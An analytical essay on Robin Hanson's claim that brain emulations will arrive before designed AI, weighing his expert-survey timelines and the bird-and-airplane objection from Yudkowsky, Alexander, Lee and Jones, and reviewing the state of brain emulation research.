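# Birds, Airplanes and Robin Hanson's Case That Brain Emulation Comes First

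## Hanson's case that brain emulation comes first

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson argues that the first machines able to take over human work wholesale will probably be software copies of particular human brains. The standard objection is based on the history of flight. Engineers learned to fly with fixed wings and propellers, without copying birds, and many people expect them to reach machine intelligence without copying brains.

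By then, science fiction writers had used the idea of copying a brain into a computer for decades, and futurists mostly debated whether it could work, when it would come and whether the copy would be conscious. Hanson wanted to know what kind of society would follow if such copies became cheap. His answer won't matter much unless the copies arrive before some other kind of machine has taken people's jobs.

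In the book's *Introduction* and opening chapters, Hanson defines an "em", short for brain emulation, as a computer model of a particular human brain. To make one, someone scans the brain to record the features of its cells and the connections between them, then builds a model whose parts handle signals the way the scanned cells did and are wired together in the same way. If the model is good enough, it responds to incoming signals with nearly the same outgoing signals as the original brain. One could talk to it and persuade it to do a job. Hanson then guesses that the next great change in human history will come from machines smart enough to substitute for human workers, and that the first of these machines will be ems, "within roughly a century or so".

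### Porting a brain

Hanson's reason for taking ems seriously comes from ordinary computing. He explained it to the science journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, using the example of porting, which means moving software to a new machine. One way to port a program is to watch it run, guess how it works, and write new software based on that guess. Another is to write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one. The old program then runs as it did before, and the emulator's writer never has to learn how the program works.

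In a brain, the cells correspond to the old computer, and the person's skills, memories and habits correspond to the program. Designed AI, which people make by writing or training software without copying any particular brain, corresponds to the fresh rewrite. An em corresponds to the port, because its builders must know how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones but don't need to know how billions of cells together produce a conversation. When Horgan asked how engineers could emulate something that scientists cannot explain, Hanson replied that explanation comes in degrees, and that people have already built working replacements for many of the organs that exchange signals with the brain. How well this reply applies to the brain itself depends on whether a model can leave out most of the brain's physical detail and still get the signals right.

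Brain emulation requires three technologies. Computers must be cheap, fast, and good at running huge numbers of calculations in parallel, because a brain's cells all work at once. Scans need enough spatial resolution to trace the connections between cells and enough chemical resolution to capture the cell features that affect signaling. Modelers need a signal-processing model for every kind of cell in the brain. Hanson told Horgan that none of the three was good enough yet, but that all of them probably would be within roughly a century. Emulation needs all three, so its date depends on whichever is ready last. Hanson's age of em begins when ems are cheap enough to displace people from almost all jobs, so a single em on a national supercomputer would not start it.

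Copying a brain without understanding it produces a machine that nobody understands. Hanson accepts this in his online summary of chapter 4, "Assumptions", where he expects people to manage only a limited set of tweaks to an em and no useful reorganization. This limit also helps his argument, because it means engineers can't immediately use the first em as a blueprint for designed AI.

### The two dates

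Ems come first only if designed AI is slower to arrive, and Hanson's main evidence that it will be slower comes from asking people. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson (2012) describes attending a conference on probability in AI about twenty years after he worked as an AI researcher at Lockheed and NASA. The demonstration that impressed him most was of a system that wrote sentences about simple videos, and human judges rated about 27 percent of its sentences true. He guessed that the field had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance from where it stood twenty years earlier to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. The few other veterans he asked there roughly agreed.

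Over the next five years he asked experts he met at other events the same question. He asked about each field as people had understood it twenty years before, so that nobody could redefine it to fit its successes. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, collects the answers in its *Hanson AI Expert Survey*. If the pace stays constant, dividing twenty years by the fraction of the distance covered in that time gives the time needed to cover all of it.

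| Year | Who answered | Field | Covered in 20 years | Whole distance at that pace | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Conference attendees | Probability in AI | 5–10% | 200–400 years | Steady |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 400 years | Steady |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | 200 years | Steady |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Over 2,000 years | Not given |
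| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | 100 years | Not given |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | – | Not given |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 2,000 years | Speeding up |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | 400 years | Slowing |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | 200 years | Slowing |
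| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | 400 years | Not given |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | 400 years | Speeding up |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | 200 years | Speeding up |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | 400 years | Speeding up |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Human-understandable explanation | Under 0.5% | Over 4,000 years | Not given |

Most of the answers are 5 or 10 percent, and Hanson bases his range of two to four centuries on them. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), he estimated that computers will be as capable as brains within a century or so if people manage to build emulations, and in two to four centuries if they don't.

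At 5 to 10 percentage points every twenty years, designed AI would gain 25 to 50 points in the century during which the three em technologies mature. That fits Hanson's statement in the chapter summary that designed AI will be less than halfway to human-level ability when ems arrive, which leaves a substantial period in which em labor is in high demand. The fit is a bit loose at the upper end because the experts were counting from about 1992. Including the first 5 or 10 points, the field would be 30 to 60 percent of the way there by 2112.

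Designed AI would not have to speed up enormously to arrive before brain emulation. A field that stood at 10 percent in 2012 needs 18 points in each of the next five 20-year periods to finish within a century, a little under twice its old pace. A field that stood at 5 percent needs 19 points per period, a little under four times its old pace. Cardie's answer of 20 percent for natural language processing, the field that later produced large language models, was already fast enough, since it leaves about eighty years to go from 2013. The answers about pace also changed over time. All the reports of steady progress date from 2012, and the four people who saw a speed-up answered between 2014 and 2016. The sample is so small and casual that this could be chance, but the whole calculation assumes a constant rate.

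### Alexander's criticisms and Hanson's reply

In *Book Review: Age of Em*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2016) liked the book very much but thought its case against early AI was weak. He reports that Hanson expects designed AI to take at least 400 years. That is the high end of the range Hanson usually gives, but Alexander's complaints do not depend on the figure.

Alexander first objected to Hanson's choice of evidence. In published surveys, hundreds of AI researchers generally predicted human-level AI in less than fifty years. By Alexander's account, Hanson acknowledged this but preferred what he had heard from experts he met informally. *AGI Timelines* (2016), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, defends Hanson's approach on the grounds that researchers can report past progress from memory but have to imagine future progress to name a date. The forecaster can then extrapolate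 from the past progress they report. Forecasters call this the outside view, and people who ignore it tend to make large errors. But the post doesn't fully endorse Hanson's choice, because the forecasting experts consulted for it recommend balancing both kinds of evidence.

AI Impacts later checked how much the form of the question mattered. A 2016 survey of machine learning researchers had also asked how much of the distance to human level their subfields had covered, and in *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI), AI Impacts ran the same extrapolation on both sets of answers. Hanson's poll gave a median of 372 years from 2020, which is the figure implied by Mitchell's answer (400 years in all, minus the 20 already spent and the 8 between 2012 and 2020). The 2016 survey gave 36 years, the same as when it asked respondents directly how long it would take to reach an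 even chance of human-level machine intelligence. So asking people to recall past progress does not, by itself, produce long timelines.

Hanson suggested that experience explained the gap, because he had questioned only people with at least twenty years in a field. Experience seems to explain part of it. Among the survey's respondents with that much experience, the median rose to 142 years, though there were only eight of them. Among those with less than ten years, it fell to 24. On Hanson's schedule, designed AI would still arrive after ems if it took 142 years, but long before them if it took 36. The veterans may have had better judgment, or they may have lived through more of the slow years, which would mislead them if the pace had really changed. Of the survey's respondents, 67 percent thought that their subfield was accelerating.

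Alexander's second complaint seems to me the most damaging of the three, so it deserves stating with care.

Hanson rejected large surveys of AI experts as possibly biased but did not, as far as Alexander could tell, ask any neuroscientists when brain scanning and simulation would be ready. His estimate of a century for ems rests on his own judgment and on articles by futurists enthusiastic about the idea. If specialists in scanning and cell modeling had reported 5 to 10 percent of the needed progress in twenty years, the same arithmetic would put ems two to four centuries away as well, and nobody could say whether ems or AI would come first.

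The third complaint is that AI research should speed up as the economy grows, supporting technology improves and funding increases. Hanson answers in the book that extra research funding usually buys much less than a proportionate amount of extra progress. Alexander looked up the 2011 study by Alston and colleagues that Hanson cites for this and found that it relates crop productivity to government spending on agricultural research. He added that private research spending often has much larger effects. *AGI Timelines* corrects Alexander on one point, noting that Hanson raises the subject in two other places, where he also cites a 2004 paper by Ulku on total research spending in 30 countries.

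Even if returns are less than proportionate, more spending still speeds up progress. If the pace of progress grew only with the square root of spending, four times the money would double it, which at the upper end of Hanson's range is enough for designed AI to catch up. The Bayesian Investor post estimates a chance of perhaps 15 percent that Hanson is basically right about the timing of designed AI, given his assumptions about ems.

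In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson did not separately defend the dates. He wrote that Alexander accepted nearly everything within the book's main focus, which is what would happen if cheap ems were the next huge social change. He called the likelihood of that scenario an auxiliary topic on which he claimed less expertise. The rest of the post discusses whether the lives of hard-working ems would have value.

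The odds he gives elsewhere are similarly modest. He told Horgan that a future scenario deserves a book if it has at least a one percent chance of happening. In a passage Alexander quotes from the book, Hanson expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10 percent unconditionally. If those minimums were his actual estimates, and the analysis were useless whenever the assumptions failed, he would be giving the assumptions about a one in three chance of holding.

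When GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, Hanson still guessed, in *When will computers be smarter than humans*, that emulation was "a bit more likely" than AI based on large language models to reach human level first. Another later post, *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, depends less on timing. He argued there that if no single team ever invents a machine with the full range of human abilities, plenty of tasks will probably remain for ems whenever they arrive, and that his scenario stays relevant even if ems earn only 10 percent of world income.

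## The objection from birds and airplanes, and Hanson's answer

Hanson faced the objection from flight years before his book came out. In November 2007 he had an invitation to write for an issue of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum on the "singularity", meaning rapid and large social change caused by machines with at least human-level intelligence. He wrote to online mailing lists where many people expected such machines soon, explained why he expected emulation to succeed first, and asked for the best opposing analyses, especially arguments that could convince a wide academic audience.

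Richard Loosemore, who was working on his own approach to AI, rejected both routes. He blamed slow progress on AI researchers' reluctance to learn from psychology, and he wanted them to imitate the human mind at the level of cognition, not neurons. He thought supporters of brain emulation were far too optimistic, because they ignored how the brain works at the functional level and had no tools for observing a living brain in enough detail.

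Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, left the dates aside and argued about which technology would come first. He asked whether people had ever first obtained a useful effect by copying biology at a low level of organization without understanding how that level produced the effect. One minor example wouldn't have surprised him, but three examples, or one important one, would have.

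He drew two lessons from history. First, engineers eventually understand and reproduce natural phenomena that once seemed deeply mysterious. Second, because they understand a phenomenon by the time they reproduce it, they work backward from the result they want and don't need to copy nature's parts. Cars don't reproduce the biochemistry of horses, sonar doesn't reproduce that of bats, and dam builders don't use the beaver's methods. Yudkowsky added that compasses aren't copied from pigeons and suspension bridges don't reproduce the biochemistry of spiders.

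Yudkowsky argued that copying a brain looks easier than designing a mind because people judge by what they can picture with the knowledge they have. In 1890 it was easy to imagine a machine that looked and flew like a bird, and hard to imagine one that worked differently, but this didn't affect which would fly first. Similarly, people can now picture someone copying a brain cell by cell, but they can't picture a finished theory of intelligence. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who infers from this that the copy will come first is treating ignorance as knowledge.

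He also asked anyone who thought the brain was an exception to name a sign that a forecaster could have noticed in advance, one that separates the rare phenomenon people copy blindly from the many they understand and then engineer. The only candidate he could think of was the claim that this time the phenomenon really is mysterious, but flight had looked just as hopeless to people who watched the early machines fail.

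Yudkowsky claimed only that emulation would not produce the first AI. He did not predict how soon AI would come. Similarly, nobody in 1880 could have shown that powered flight would arrive before 1900, but a sensible person could have guessed that some machine unlike a bird would fly before anyone reproduced a bird's tendons, muscles, skeleton and wingbeat.

Hanson (2007), in *Re: What best evidence for fast AI?*, answered the next day, 11 November. He knew of no important case of people copying a biological system without understanding it, and he agreed that the lack of one "should give us pause". But he wrote that people often copy non-biological systems this way when the systems are complex and what matters is mainly their computed input-output behavior, meaning which outputs they give for which inputs. People record music and films, port software, and reverse-engineer devices by copying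 complex designs they don't fully understand. Organizations copy each other's procedures in much the same way. Nobody built cars, sonar or dams to reproduce behavior of that kind, and Hanson asked whether anyone had ever before wanted the input-output behavior of complex biological software.

Hanson's article, *The Economics of the Singularity*, appeared in June 2008. Econlib (2008) quoted the passage on consequences, in which he writes that if the next transition followed the pattern of the last two, a world economy that doubles every 15 years would soon take between a week and a month to double.

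### Physical effects and computed behavior

Hanson answers by narrowing the reference class, the set of past cases used as a guide to the new one. His narrower class reflects a real difference, although narrowing a class can also be a way to evade an awkward precedent. A perfect computer simulation of a bird flies only inside the simulation, because real flight requires reproducing the bird's strength and weight in the physical world. A perfect simulation of a pocket calculator gives sums as good as the calculator's own, because only the signals have to be copied. The distinction also meets Yudkowsky's demand for a difference that could be identified in advance, since a forecaster in 1880 could have seen that people envied birds for their lift and not for their signals.

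The examples from the exchange sort as follows.

| Original | Raised by | What people wanted | Kind of original | How they got it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | Yudkowsky | Physical effect | Natural | New design (car) |
| Beaver dam | Yudkowsky | Physical effect | Natural | New design (dam) |
| Spider's thread | Yudkowsky | Physical effect | Natural | New design (suspension bridge) |
| Bat's echolocation | Yudkowsky | Signals, fairly simple | Natural | New design (sonar) |
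| Pigeon's sense of direction | Yudkowsky | Signals, very simple | Natural | New design (compass) |
| Music and films | Hanson | Signals, always the same | Man-made | Copy of the output |
| Old software | Hanson | Computed behavior | Man-made | Copy, run on an emulator |
| Complex devices | Hanson | Either | Man-made | Copy of the design |
| Office procedures | Hanson | Computed behavior, loosely | Man-made | Copy of the steps |

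The only originals in the table that people copied were man-made, so the examples can't show whether people copy things because they want signals from them or because other people made them. The second explanation is quite plausible. Software is a string of exact symbols written for a machine whose instructions somebody chose and usually documented, and the brain has no such documentation. Sonar and the compass are the only cases where the original was natural and people wanted signals from it, and engineers designed both from scratch. That favors Yudkowsky a little, although neither device does anything as complicated as what Hanson had in mind.

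Hanson's own examples also vary in how well they support his case. A recording of a song captures only the sound and can't respond to a request, but an em has to respond to things its original never heard. Of the four kinds of copying he listed, porting comes closest to what he needs, because the ported program accepts new inputs.

Tim Tyler's *Against Whole Brain Emulation* disputes even that comparison. Tyler argues that an emulator is worth writing because most of the complexity is in the program being ported. In a brain, he says, most of the complexity comes from the small-scale structure and the environment, and no natural boundary separates the program from the machine that runs it. If he is right, writing the emulator would be most of the work.

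The ear is a candidate for a natural system in the class of complex computed behavior. In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, Hanson points to 200,000 people with artificial ears, which take over the job of a biological signal processor. But the designers of those devices understood fairly well what the ear does with sound, and they did not rebuild it cell by cell. The artificial ear is good evidence that a machine can replace a natural signal processor, but it is not the blind copy that Yudkowsky asked about. Cloning is closer to a blind copy, since it duplicates a whole animal, brain included, and nobody needs to understand how an embryo builds one. Living cells do all the building, though, and the result is another animal.

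The brain provides many more cases, and they are a problem for Hanson. People have long wanted to reproduce parts of its input-output behavior, such as arithmetic and chess, and they did so by writing programs rather than by scanning brains. Tyler has made a similar point in online discussion. He grants that people scan pictures, films and sound, but notes that a great deal of machine intelligence already exists and none of it came from a scan.

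Hanson could reply that arithmetic and chess are small parts of what a brain does, with rules that fit on a page. One of Tyler's opponents in that discussion gave a reason to think the rest is different. The problem of flight can be defined without reference to birds, whereas much of what people call intelligence is knowledge of a particular human setting. A robot butler, for example, has to know what words mean to the people it serves. This makes humans more relevant to building intelligent machines than birds were to building airplanes, but it doesn't make a scan necessary, since a machine might learn the same things from what people write and do. And if only the whole range of human behavior counts as complex enough, Hanson's class of natural systems contains only the human brain, the case in dispute, and so has no track record.

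### Alexander's version

Scott Alexander raised a similar objection in his 2016 *Book Review*, and called it "a very Hansonian counterargument", presumably because Hanson often forecasts from comparable past cases. Alexander wrote that people have always developed new technology before they understood the relevant biology. They built automobiles using the physics of combustion, not mechanical imitations of myosin and actin, the proteins that make muscles contract. The Wright brothers took inspiration from birds, but their first plane did not flap its wings. Power plants burn coal or split uranium, and don't use the Krebs cycle, the chain of reactions through which cells extract energy from food.

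The dates mostly support him. Karl Benz patented his motor car in 1886, but physiologists did not work out how actin and myosin filaments slide past one another until 1954. Coal-fired power stations were running in the 1880s, half a century before Hans Krebs described his cycle. Uranium is a poor example, because nuclear power stations came after Krebs's work.

In explaining why engineers succeed, Yudkowsky emphasizes that they understand the phenomenon, while Alexander emphasizes that they can ignore the biology. Alexander argues that "even slavishly copying biology is really hard" and cites the poor results of attempts to simulate a worm with only a few neurons.

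Hanson's post in reply to the review does not answer this argument. His 2007 answer would address part of it, since muscles and power plants supply force and energy, not signals, and so belong in the same category as the horse and the beaver dam. It would not address Alexander's remark about slavish copying. An em requires cell models, which involve a great deal of biology, and car builders never had to learn anything comparable about muscle.

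### What the Wright brothers took from birds

The Wrights did study birds. In May 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute that buzzards seemed to recover their balance after a gust by twisting the tips of their wings. The brothers controlled their gliders and their 1903 airplane in a similar way, with cables that twisted the wings so that one side lifted more than the other. But decades later Orville wrote that they had worked out their principles first and then watched birds to see whether birds used them too, and that he could think of nothing they had first learned from a bird.

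On either account, they took at most a principle of control from birds. They chose their wing shapes by testing small models in a wind tunnel, and they used propellers and a gasoline engine for thrust. In the dispute about minds, their method corresponds to brain-inspired AI, which borrows principles from brains without reproducing any individual brain. Tyler does not object to using the brain for clues, which he calls a much more moderate and defensible idea than emulation.

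The Wright brothers understood lift, balance and turning well enough to build a flying machine without fully understanding birds. This refines Yudkowsky's lesson that understanding comes before duplication. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo cites an account of early observers who saw buzzards glide from horizon to horizon without flapping and supposed that the birds drew some lifting essence from the air. He also found that there is still no comprehensive aerodynamic theory of flapping flight.

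Kokotajlo thinks that even the Wright brothers' insights mattered less than people suppose. He and a research assistant collected data on the power-to-weight ratios of engines, and found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle on this measure. He concludes that insight and experiment determined who flew first, but not the decade in which it happened. With much more powerful engines, a crude design would have been enough. Kokotajlo is writing about how soon AI will arrive, and he calls the case of flight weak evidence on that question. In the dispute with Hanson, it suggests that designed AI could arrive before brain emulation without any deep theory of intelligence, if more computing power helps AI the way better engines helped airplanes.

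In a 2008 exchange of blog comments, Yudkowsky told Hanson that he wouldn't advise anyone to put venture capital into building a flying machine by emulating a bird. Hanson replied that if airplanes had been hard enough to design, people might well have first flown by emulating birds. On this view, the Wrights' success is evidence that people could design a flying machine in 1903, and whether they can design a mind is a separate question. The reply is fair, but it means Hanson can't claim that the history of engineering favors copying. He needs independent evidence that designing a mind is very hard.

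### Arguing from resemblance

The comparison with flight remains popular, though often to support other conclusions. In *When Planes Fly Better than Birds*, the Cambridge computer scientist Soumya Banerjee (2025) uses it to ask whether AI systems should think like humans. He contrasts programs modeled on human cognition with systems built for performance alone, and names the Go program AlphaGo, GPT-style language models and the protein-structure program AlphaFold as successes that did not need human-like reasoning. All three produce computed behavior, so Hanson couldn't set them aside as he set aside cars and dams. Banerjee doesn't include scanned brains among the options.

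Banerjee also warns that the analogy may mislead. Flight obeys physical laws that engineers understand well, whereas intelligence is tied to goals, values and contexts, and people want AI to be safe, comprehensible and fair as well as effective. He therefore favors hybrids that combine the strengths of machines with those of human cognition. His caution applies more to which machines people should want than to which will come first, since a machine that is hard to understand can still arrive early.

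In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky attacked the argument that a machine will do what a brain does because it resembles a brain. Inventors had once given their machines flapping wings because birds flap, and the machines stayed on the ground. The Wrights' plane would have flown even if birds had never existed. The Wrights calculated that it would fly, and Yudkowsky was fairly confident that they did so without referring to birds.

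Taken strictly, this warning also covers his argument of the year before. He argued from resemblance when he expected artificial minds to develop as flight did because both minds and flight are natural marvels that engineers wanted to reproduce. He has a partial defense, since he used several cases, and used them to predict what engineers would do, not how a machine would work. But he collected the cases from memory and acknowledged at the time that there might be counterexamples he wasn't recalling. Kokotajlo would like to see a more thorough investigation of attempts to design something with an obvious biological counterpart, to find out whether flight was typical. Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson offered one. In a comment on the essay, Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky was simply telling people to prefer better analogies, ones that compare fundamental features rather than surface ones.

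Yudkowsky also allows an exception. If the internal structures of two processes match to many decimal places, then what is true of one can almost be proved of the other. Two deterministic computations with the same data and rules must give the same outputs. An em is supposed to match its original brain in roughly this way, and Hanson had protested in 2008 that emulation uses a brain's abilities directly and hardly relies on vague analogies. But Yudkowsky added that a single internal difference, even one flipped bit, can remove the guarantee. An em would differ from its original in many ways, because its makers would deliberately leave out most of the brain's physical detail.

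## Whether a brain can be copied without being understood

Brain emulation is possible only if modelers can leave out most of a brain's physical detail without changing what the brain does. Hanson explained why he expects they can in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, a 2011 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He was answering the technology writer Timothy Lee, who saw no reason to think anyone would ever make a working software copy of a brain.

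### The decoupling argument

Hanson treats the brain as a signal processor, a physical system whose function is to keep a certain relation between incoming and outgoing signals. Every such system has far more degrees of freedom (independent ways its physical state can vary) than its signals need. In a pocket calculator, the chip's atoms can vibrate and its temperature can change, but the sum depends only on whether certain voltages are high or low.

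If a calculator's signals varied with its temperature, it would give different sums on warm days. A system that processes signals reliably must therefore insulate them from most of its other physical details. Hanson calls this decoupling, and he thinks it holds whether the designer is an engineer or natural selection. He allows for an occasional exception, because some signal processors deliberately use random noise and can take it from almost anywhere.

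People therefore need to identify only a signal processor's internal signals and how each part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones in order to copy it. If they reproduce those mappings accurately enough, the copy will do what the original did.

Hanson admits that nobody knows how many signals a brain has. He is confident that it has vastly fewer signals than physical degrees of freedom, but there are so many degrees of freedom that even a tiny fraction of that number could be too many to scan or compute.

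His main example is the artificial ear, or cochlear implant. In a healthy ear, thousands of hair cells respond to different pitches and pass signals to the auditory nerve. The implant replaces them with a microphone, a processor that divides sound into bands of pitch, and a row of one or two dozen electrodes that stimulate the nerve. It contains no model of the ear's fluid, membranes or proteins, yet most users can follow speech with it. So most of the ear's physical detail, and even many of its signals, are unnecessary for following speech.

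The ear is an easy case, however, because it converts sound into nerve signals and doesn't reason or hold memories. The replacement is also imperfect, and Hanson expects that someone with one artificial ear and one real ear could tell the difference. The user's brain makes up for the implant's errors, often after months of practice in which it learns what the unfamiliar signals mean. An em would have no second brain to make up for its errors.

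Hanson also points out that people can still do most jobs after a knock on the head, or on a moderate dose of a drug that interferes with neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons. An em that worked like a person on mild drugs would be good enough to replace human workers, so it wouldn't have to be an exact replica. But a tenth of a milligram of LSD can make someone unfit for work for most of a day. Brains tolerate only some chemical disturbances, so modelers would still have to find out which details they can safely ignore.

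### Lee on specifications, weather and proteins

In *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, Lee argued that one computer can imitate another exactly only because its designers specified which details matter. The brain has no such specification, so modelers must guess, and their guesses will always be a little wrong. Lee expected the small errors in each model neuron to compound, as they do in a weather forecast, until the simulated brain behaved very differently from the real one.

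Hanson replied that the weather has no function. He argued that brains evolved over millions of years to process signals, so they have the insulation that the weather lacks.

I think some of Lee's readers had a better answer. A forecaster's model has to predict next Tuesday's weather, but an em only has to behave as a competent person might, even if its original would behave differently. Weather models can already do the equivalent. When one simulates a whole year, it gets the individual storms wrong but still produces plausible weather. Lee could answer that a model with the wrong settings may not produce plausible behavior. A bad climate model can drift into a climate unlike any on Earth, and a bad brain model might drift into something like a seizure.

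In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, Lee moved from the example of weather to protein folding. Biologists knew the chemistry of proteins well but still couldn't compute how a given chain of amino acids would fold. Lee doubted that even the most powerful computers would manage it for an arbitrary protein within his readers' lifetimes. He concluded that people can know all the parts of a system and still be unable to calculate what the whole will do. Hanson answered, as before, that protein folding doesn't process signals.

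Lee's example is now out of date because he underestimated what computers could do. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of a great many proteins, often about as accurately as a laboratory measurement. But it is designed AI that learned from shapes biologists had already measured, and it doesn't simulate the physics of a folding molecule. Its success is therefore more encouraging for designed AI than for simulation.

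Lee also accused Hanson of changing his claim. As Lee understood it, Hanson had said in a podcast interview that people could port a brain without understanding in any detail how it works. Now Hanson wanted them to identify the signals and mappings of every part, which Lee considered a good deal of understanding. Hanson's main concession in reply was that copying a brain takes some understanding of its cells. He wrote that nobody needs to understand the brain "beyond having decent models of each cell type as a signal processor". He added that good models existed for some types and that people "just need to do the same" for the others.

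### Jones on molecules

The physicist Richard Jones doubts that models of cells would be enough. In *Your mind will not be uploaded*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, he compares the brain with the processor in a mobile phone. No two phone chips are identical at the atomic level, but engineers can predict what each will do because they designed its circuits with sharp thresholds that keep small differences from affecting the result. Jones sees no reason why evolution would have separated the brain's information processing from its physical details in this way. In a brain, the information being processed keeps altering the machinery. When someone learns something, proteins change shape and strengthen or weaken synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other.

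Jones concludes that the brain's basic unit of computation is the molecule, so a true simulation would be beyond any foreseeable computer. A model built from cells instead would need separate settings for every synapse, and those settings change over time. In *The Utopia of the Machines*, his review of *The Age of Em*, he adds that an em must be able to learn, so its makers would need both a snapshot of a brain and an accurate model of how a brain rebuilds itself.

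In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, Hanson called this generic skepticism. He wrote that evolution does use modules and abstraction, and that it gives an animal one main type of muscle, one main blood system and one main system for fast signals. He added that engineers already make chips that data can rewire, and that randomness, which Jones considers essential to the brain's chemistry, is easy to imitate. The same argument about molecules would apply to bones or lungs, he wrote, yet the makers of replacement organs never had to model molecules.

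Artificial organs rebut the claim that people can't replace what evolution made, but an artificial hip doesn't have to contain anything its owner has learned. A model of a cell type describes what all cells of that type have in common, while a person's memories presumably depend on how individual cells and synapses differ. A scan would have to capture those differences, and neither Jones nor Hanson could say how many chemical measurements per synapse that would take. Hanson also asks for a copy that can hold down a job, whereas Jones asks for one whose outputs nobody could tell from the original's.

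### From a mechanical bird to an airplane

Hanson's concession about cell types allows a stronger form of the bird objection. AISafety.info, a question-and-answer website about AI risk, presents it in *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). If inventors in 1900 had had a mechanical bird that mostly worked, they could have used what they had learned to build a fixed-wing airplane, which is much simpler. Similarly, people who model the parts of a brain to copy it will probably learn enough to build brain-inspired AI before they finish the copy. In a comment under his second post, Lee similarly wrote that strong AI, if it ever came, would come from people who understood the brain at a high level and rebuilt its abilities with ordinary software.

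This version doesn't depend on cars or beaver dams, so Hanson can't answer it the way he answered Yudkowsky in 2007. The decoupling argument even supports it. If a brain circuit's useful work is a fairly simple mapping from inputs to outputs, anyone who has found the mapping can write a program for it without copying the circuit.

Hanson's reply is that people can know the cells well and still learn little about the mind. Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a June mailing-list exchange with Rafal Smigrodzki, compared the brain to dozens of old financial programs that do similar jobs. The programs are tangled spaghetti code and survive only as object code, the machine instructions without the readable text that programmers wrote. Extracting a general financial program from them would be very hard. They were discussing whether people who already had ems could derive a generic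 human mind from them, but anyone looking for design principles in a half-finished emulation would face the same difficulty.

Smigrodzki thought the comparison was wrong. He argued that the brain is plainly modular, since engineers can bypass the cerebellum and spinal cord and move a limb with a few hundred electrodes and some crude software. He also argued that brains organize themselves from a small number of principles, so most of an adult brain's complexity is learned. Smigrodzki (2016) had compared the cortex to AlphaGo that March in *sciam blog article*, and expected AlphaGo's learning algorithm to be many times shorter than a description of the trained player. Hanson replied that programs that learn can be tangled too, and that nobody knows that brains are more modular than typical software.

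This reply seems to conflict with the one Hanson gave Jones, that evolution favors modules and abstraction. Both can be true, because a cell can keep its signals separate from its chemistry even if the signals of different brain regions are thoroughly mixed together. But Hanson has evidence for that separation within cells, while his claim about the mixing between regions rests mostly on an analogy with old software.

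The analogy also leaves out the tools an emulation project would have. Its researchers could run the emulated brain, stop it, switch off one part and see what changed, much as programmers do to work out what a piece of object code does.

Neuroscientists have already found some principles in wiring diagrams. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) describes a ring of neurons in the fruit fly's brain that works as a compass, with activity moving around the ring as the fly turns. He thinks the wiring behind the fly's eye closely resembles a convolutional network, a standard design for software that recognizes images. AI researchers have also borrowed from brains without a complete map. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima based an ancestor of today's convolutional networks on what physiologists had found in the visual cortex of cats.

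Hanson's reply gives a good reason to expect that a full understanding of the brain will come slowly, but brain-inspired AI may not need one. A few borrowed principles could be enough, as they were for the airplane, unless human-level intelligence requires very many separate mechanisms. If it does, people with a nearly finished emulation might find it easier to finish it than to start again.

### What people have scanned and simulated

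When Alexander wrote his *Book Review* in 2016, brain simulation had a poor record. He described attempts to simulate the nematode *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons, as "a litany of failures". Even OpenWorm, the leading project, was reluctant to claim that its simulation behaved much like a real worm. He also said that a $1.3 billion attempt to simulate a tiny part of a rat brain had failed spectacularly, partly because of politics.

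The field has advanced a good deal since then. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveys the work on five species, and *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) adds estimates of cost and timing. The table combines their findings with the 2026 work on flies.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | What models reproduce |
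|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 300 | All, in ten individuals | About half, in a worm held still | Basic behaviors in a simulated body |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | About 80% of the brain | Eye control, swimming with a moving scene |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | All, in both sexes | Tens of thousands | Feeding, grooming, walking |
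| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2% | About 1 million | Activity in pieces of cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | Less than a millionth | Tiny samples from patients | Simplified activity with guessed wiring |

Nobody has yet fully emulated the worm, although biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Schons blames a shortage of data rather than computing power, since a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. A wiring diagram shows which cells connect but not how each one responds, and researchers have to watch the cells at work to learn that. A crawling worm twists and swings its head so much that researchers have recorded less than a third of its neurons while it moved freely. We can therefore learn more from the worm about how hard it is to measure cells, which Hanson said people "just need" to do, than about whether emulation can work.

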